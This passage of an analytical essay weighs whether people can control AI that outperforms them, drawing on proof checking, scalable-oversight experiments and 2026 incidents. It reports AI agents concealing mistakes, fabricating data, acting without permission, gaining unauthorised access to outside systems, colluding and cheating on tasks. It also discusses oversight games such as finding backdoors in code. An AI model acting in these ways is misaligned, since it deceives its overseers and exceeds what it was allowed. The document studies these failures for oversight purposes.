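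People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes a complex number and gives another one. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of ½. Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, expresses this in a few lines: for every complex number *s*, if zeta of *s* is zero and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is ½.

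A small mistake in the statement or its definitions could make the proof worthless. If someone defined the zeta function wrongly, so that it was never zero, the statement would be trivially true because there would be no zeros to check. Lean would accept a valid proof of it that had nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis. Someone therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. They also have to check the assumptions, since Lean allows a writer to add axioms, and an axiom could simply assert the hypothesis. Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on.

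This leaves people with a manageable amount to read instead of 17 million lines, and it lets them control which theorems they believe, however superior the AI is at mathematics. But it doesn't give them control over the AI in other respects, because a valid proof is no evidence about what else the AI did while finding it.

### Work without a proof checker

Suppose a government asks an AI whether a new housing policy would reduce homelessness over ten years, and the AI predicts a fall of 20%. No program can check this prediction. The government can wait ten years, but even then it will not know how many people would have been homeless without the policy. Officials may also disagree about who counts as homeless, so the question has no agreed formal statement.

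A record of past forecasts helps if results come quickly. But it takes about a hundred predictions to distinguish a forecaster whose "70% likely" events happen 70% of the time from one whose events happen 60% of the time. An AI could make a hundred short-term predictions in a week. Its forecasts about the next decade would take far longer to test, and they might be poor even if its short-term predictions were good.

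Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, argues that these predictions are already false or soon will be. If the reply is right, people will have to judge forecasts from an AI that is better at forecasting than they are.

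Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. When they asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is partly good news for control, since AI is furthest ahead on tasks that people can check most easily. But the reviewers could judge the papers confidently because they were better at research than the agents. If AI improves at open-ended work, reviewers' judgement will matter more but become less reliable.

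In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested how well a weaker judge can assess a stronger AI. Two AI models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story chose between them. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. Weaker AI models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

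The debaters' main advantage in this experiment was that they had the text and the judge did not. Quotations from the story could make up for much of that. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested debate on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable. On those tasks, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered the question directly.

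*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues, examined what happens as the gap in ability grows. It measured the gap in Elo points, the system used to rank chess players. At a gap of 400 points, the stronger player should win about ten times for every loss. The study used four games in which an overseer tries to stop a stronger AI from getting away with something, and allowed for intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. These are its estimates of how often oversight would succeed at a gap of 400 points:

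| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debating the answer to a question | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap widens. They come from games rather than real attempts to escape control, and better methods might raise them. But they suggest that the judge's advantage is limited and depends heavily on the task. A proof checker can be almost arbitrarily less intelligent than the AI it checks, but a judge of arguments or code has to be closer to the AI's level.

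People could also have several AIs criticise each other's work. Someone might not understand an AI's housing forecast, but a rival AI could point out an assumption that they can check. This would fail if the AIs agreed to cover for each other. Drexler thinks such collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt, which is plausible for systems with different training and no shared history, but less so for copies of the same model, which may make the same mistakes even without colluding.

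### How people could lose these advantages

People could lose access to tools as good as the agents they face. A company's newest agent may be better than anything available outside the company. It might also be impossible to train certain skills without producing aims, in which case there would be no equivalent tool. Grace lists this among the advantages that agents might keep. Hankins's argument would then fail for those skills, even if it worked for the rest.

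People could also lose the ability to review what AI does. Gwern compares human reviewers to drivers who follow satellite navigation until they can no longer find their own way. Reviewers in this position can still override the AI, but they don't know when they should. Even proof checking is vulnerable, because someone has to be able to spot a faulty definition, and fewer people may learn to do so if AI does most of the mathematics.

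People could voluntarily remove the limits on AI's power. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), an article by Kapoor and others, looks for agreement with forecasters who expect superintelligence soon. It accepts that nobody has solved alignment, so safety cannot depend on training alone. It recommends keeping AI from running critical systems autonomously, requiring openness from developers, using independent auditors and preventing AI from improving itself without monitoring. If control depends on measures like these, people will not keep it by default. A company that gave an agent unrestricted access to save a few salaries, for example, would be giving up control.

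AI could also surpass people in the abilities that control relies on, such as deception, finding flaws in software and persuasion. Better tools can help people with the first two. Persuasion is harder to counter because it targets the supervisor, who decides what the tools are used for. A second AI could warn of attempted manipulation, but the supervisor would still have to believe the warning. *AI as Normal Technology* does not claim that people could control AI that is better than them at everything. It describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's and says "We do not know" what comes after that.

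## What today's systems show about control and superiority

By late 2026, AI that outperforms people at some tasks was driving on public roads, writing software and running experiments. How well people have controlled these systems is evidence about whether they can control AI that is superior only at some tasks, and perhaps about AI that might come later. "Under control" can mean very different things in these cases, depending on who controlled what, and how.

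### Driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis seem to do a dangerous job better than people. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the cars had driven over 270 million miles with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on November 11. It did so because earlier corrective actions and restrictions had not kept the cars out of construction zones, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo complied and also took its cars off freeways in its other markets, which the order did not cover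 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

The DMV used Waymo's permits to control where its cars could drive. Officials did not have to drive better than the cars or understand their software. They only had to be able to find out what had happened, and Waymo had to need the permits. A bank's regulator is in a similar position, but a bad loan is easier to hide than a car on a freeway. In this case, another driver had filmed the car that tried to pass the officers.

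The officers directing traffic next to the car had much less control over it, and it did not do what they wanted. An office that could restrict the whole fleet could control the same car easily.

The incidents also fit one premise of the requirement thesis. The cars are better than people at avoiding injuries, but in these incidents they were worse than a competent driver at following signs and police directions. An average over 270 million miles can obscure a weakness like this. It also can't show whether the ban made travel safer, because passengers may have switched to human drivers, who crash more often overall. Even if the ban made travel less safe, it would still be an exercise of control, since people can control a machine and make bad decisions about it.

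Chess engines had already shown that people can control a machine that is better than they are at its task. Waymo's cars show the same for a machine that moves among people and could kill them. But skill at driving does not include keeping a permit, just as skill at chess does not include keeping the power on, and nothing suggests that the cars plan for a ban. Only Waymo could have resisted one, and it is run by people with a business to lose. The case is therefore weak evidence about an AI that could foresee a ban and work to prevent it.

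### Human steering at Google DeepMind

Control over AI research matters more because it includes control over what the next AI will be like. In October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer the AI or do part of the work.

The figure measures how often people took part, not how much power they had. If a change needs a human only because the AI can't finish it alone, the human's role will shrink as the AI improves. The other 12% of changes weren't necessarily outside human control, since the company could presumably reverse them.

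The share of changes that people steer could also fall without anyone deciding to give up control. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a week, and steering one takes ten minutes. Steering 88% of them takes about 1,470 hours, a week's work for 37 people. If AI then makes ten times as many changes and the company hires nobody, those 37 people can steer fewer than 9% of them.

Google DeepMind has since begun to delegate more. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports that agents now manage part of the lab's computing budget, which they spend on experiments they choose to help develop the next Gemini. The lab has not disclosed how large this part is. It says that it keeps the agents' reasoning visible to humans. People can still limit the agents' computing through the budget, but they no longer choose each experiment. Visible reasoning helps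 only if someone has time to read it and it shows what the agents are doing.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of the Gemini models, insists that full recursive self-improvement is still far away. But in an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because the second refers to AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The second statement is harder to reconcile with the October report, which found no significant speed-up in the lab's progress. The effect may be recent, or it may be a major factor without being large enough to measure.

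### Agents that exceeded their instructions

OpenAI's agents are better evidence that control can fail. By October 16, 2026, the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Six of the cases, published in September, came from training or evaluation. They included attempts to conceal mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*).

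OpenAI's staff were supposed to control these agents through training, restrictions and monitoring, but these measures did not reliably keep the agents within their instructions. The company could still stop or slow its own work, which is a cruder kind of control. After the year's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety, according to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Many of the cases were therefore probably failures of controllability as Li and colleagues define it, but not a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it.

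Timing may be a bigger problem than the number of cases. OpenAI rated two of the four cases it published in October "critical", but Forlini reports that the company did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, OpenAI could have stopped the machines but did not know it had a reason to.

The agents were also far from fully superior to people. Even the best models of the time made mistakes on the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that AI doesn't have to surpass people in every domain to be hard to control. A more limited system can be hard to control if people use it very widely or connect it to important decisions.

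This does not directly support the exclusion thesis. A dog that slips its lead escapes its owner's control, though it is better than its owner at little besides running. The agents' failures show that partial superiority does not guarantee control, but they do not show that superiority caused the failures.

### More incidents or more reports

The number of cases depends partly on how much people use AI, how much they let it do on its own, and how much companies disclose, so the 19 cases alone don't show that AI is getting harder to control.

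*More use* can produce more incidents even if AI becomes more reliable. If agents cause five incidents in a million tasks one year and 19 in ten million the next, the number of incidents almost quadruples while the rate per task falls by more than half.

*More autonomy* gives an agent more chances to go wrong before anyone checks. An agent with a 0.1% chance of exceeding its instructions in any given hour has about a 10% chance of doing so during a 100-hour task, even though it is no less obedient than in a one-hour task.

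More disclosure makes old problems look new, and a company that publishes nothing would appear to have no incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September cases were the first it published under a new framework for reporting such behaviour.

Rates are more informative than counts, but they depend heavily on the situation. In a test of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model ran without the cyber safeguards that come with the company's generally released models. In a separate, much broader search of about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic found four incidents,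 or about one per 120 million transcripts, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

Neither figure measures the chance that an agent will misbehave in ordinary use. The first comes from a test that gave the model both the task and the opportunity to do harm, and the second includes a great many transcripts in which it had no such opportunity. Human error also contributed to the four incidents, because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet.

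The broad search of 481 million transcripts is somewhat reassuring about undiscovered cases, because it found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. Anthropic had found three of them in a search of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in transcripts that search had missed. However, the company used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that looked suspicious, so the result depends on how well Claude judges other Claude models.

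### Low risk from limited ability

A good safety record can come entirely from causes other than control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Part of the argument is about ability, since the models probably lack "strong covert capabilities" (roughly, skill at acting unnoticed). Another part is about alignment, since the company considers severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere very unlikely. The report also argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model were misaligned.

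METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment.

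If they are right, people were safe mostly because the models could not do enough damage. Suppose a model has one chance in 1,000 of causing a catastrophe if it tries. The overall risk is then at most 0.1% whatever the model's aims, so developers could ignore them. If a later model would succeed half the time, the chance of its trying must be no more than 0.2% to keep the risk at 0.1%, and developers would need to know its aims very well to confirm that.

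METR (2026) had already relied on a model's limited ability in May 2026, when it agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate, but other evidence indicated that the model was incapable of such research in key domains.

This kind of reassurance has been getting weaker. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its August report, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still rated the catastrophic risk from the company's July models as low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities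 are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities needed for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Relying on an AI's weakness for safety becomes a problem if the AI gets stronger or if people can't tell how strong it is.

METR also has much less power than California's DMV. It can publish an opinion, but it can't withdraw a permit, and it depends on Anthropic for information. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company provided far more evidence but then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. That reason is understandable, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take much of the assessment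 on trust.

### From partial to full superiority

People with very different expectations can fit the events of 2026 to their views. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe large groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. They think the world is a year closer to the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted in their book of the same name. Skorburg thinks a takeover is unlikely for now because AI doesn't reliably do what it is capable of, and worries more about how people will rebuild their work around AI.

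The events can't do much to settle this disagreement, because the exclusion thesis is about AI that is far ahead of people. Whether or not the thesis is true, we would expect today's AI to be mostly under control, with some failures. Suppose someone gives the thesis a 50% chance of being true. If the chance of such a record is 60% when the thesis is true and 50% when it is false, they should raise their estimate only to about 55%.

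The requirement thesis has not had a real test either. It implies that an agent is not fully superior if it ignores its instructions, but today's agents also lag behind people in other ways, so they would not be fully superior even if they obeyed every order.

Projecting the record forward is risky because people relied on advantages that they might lose. Officials could see what the cars had done, engineers could finish work that the AI could not, and Anthropic's models were too limited to cause a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a widening gap between AI's capabilities and people's capacity to control them does not by itself mean that control is inadequate. Control could remain adequate as capabilities grow, then fail once they pass some limit. From past success, people can tell only that AI has not yet passed that limit, not how close it is.

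It might help to track how long failures go unnoticed and how hard they are to reverse. California restricted Waymo's cars six days after three of them drove into the construction closure, while two of OpenAI's critical cases went unnoticed for months. Longer delays as agents become more capable would be a warning sign, even if people could still switch every agent off. But Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.
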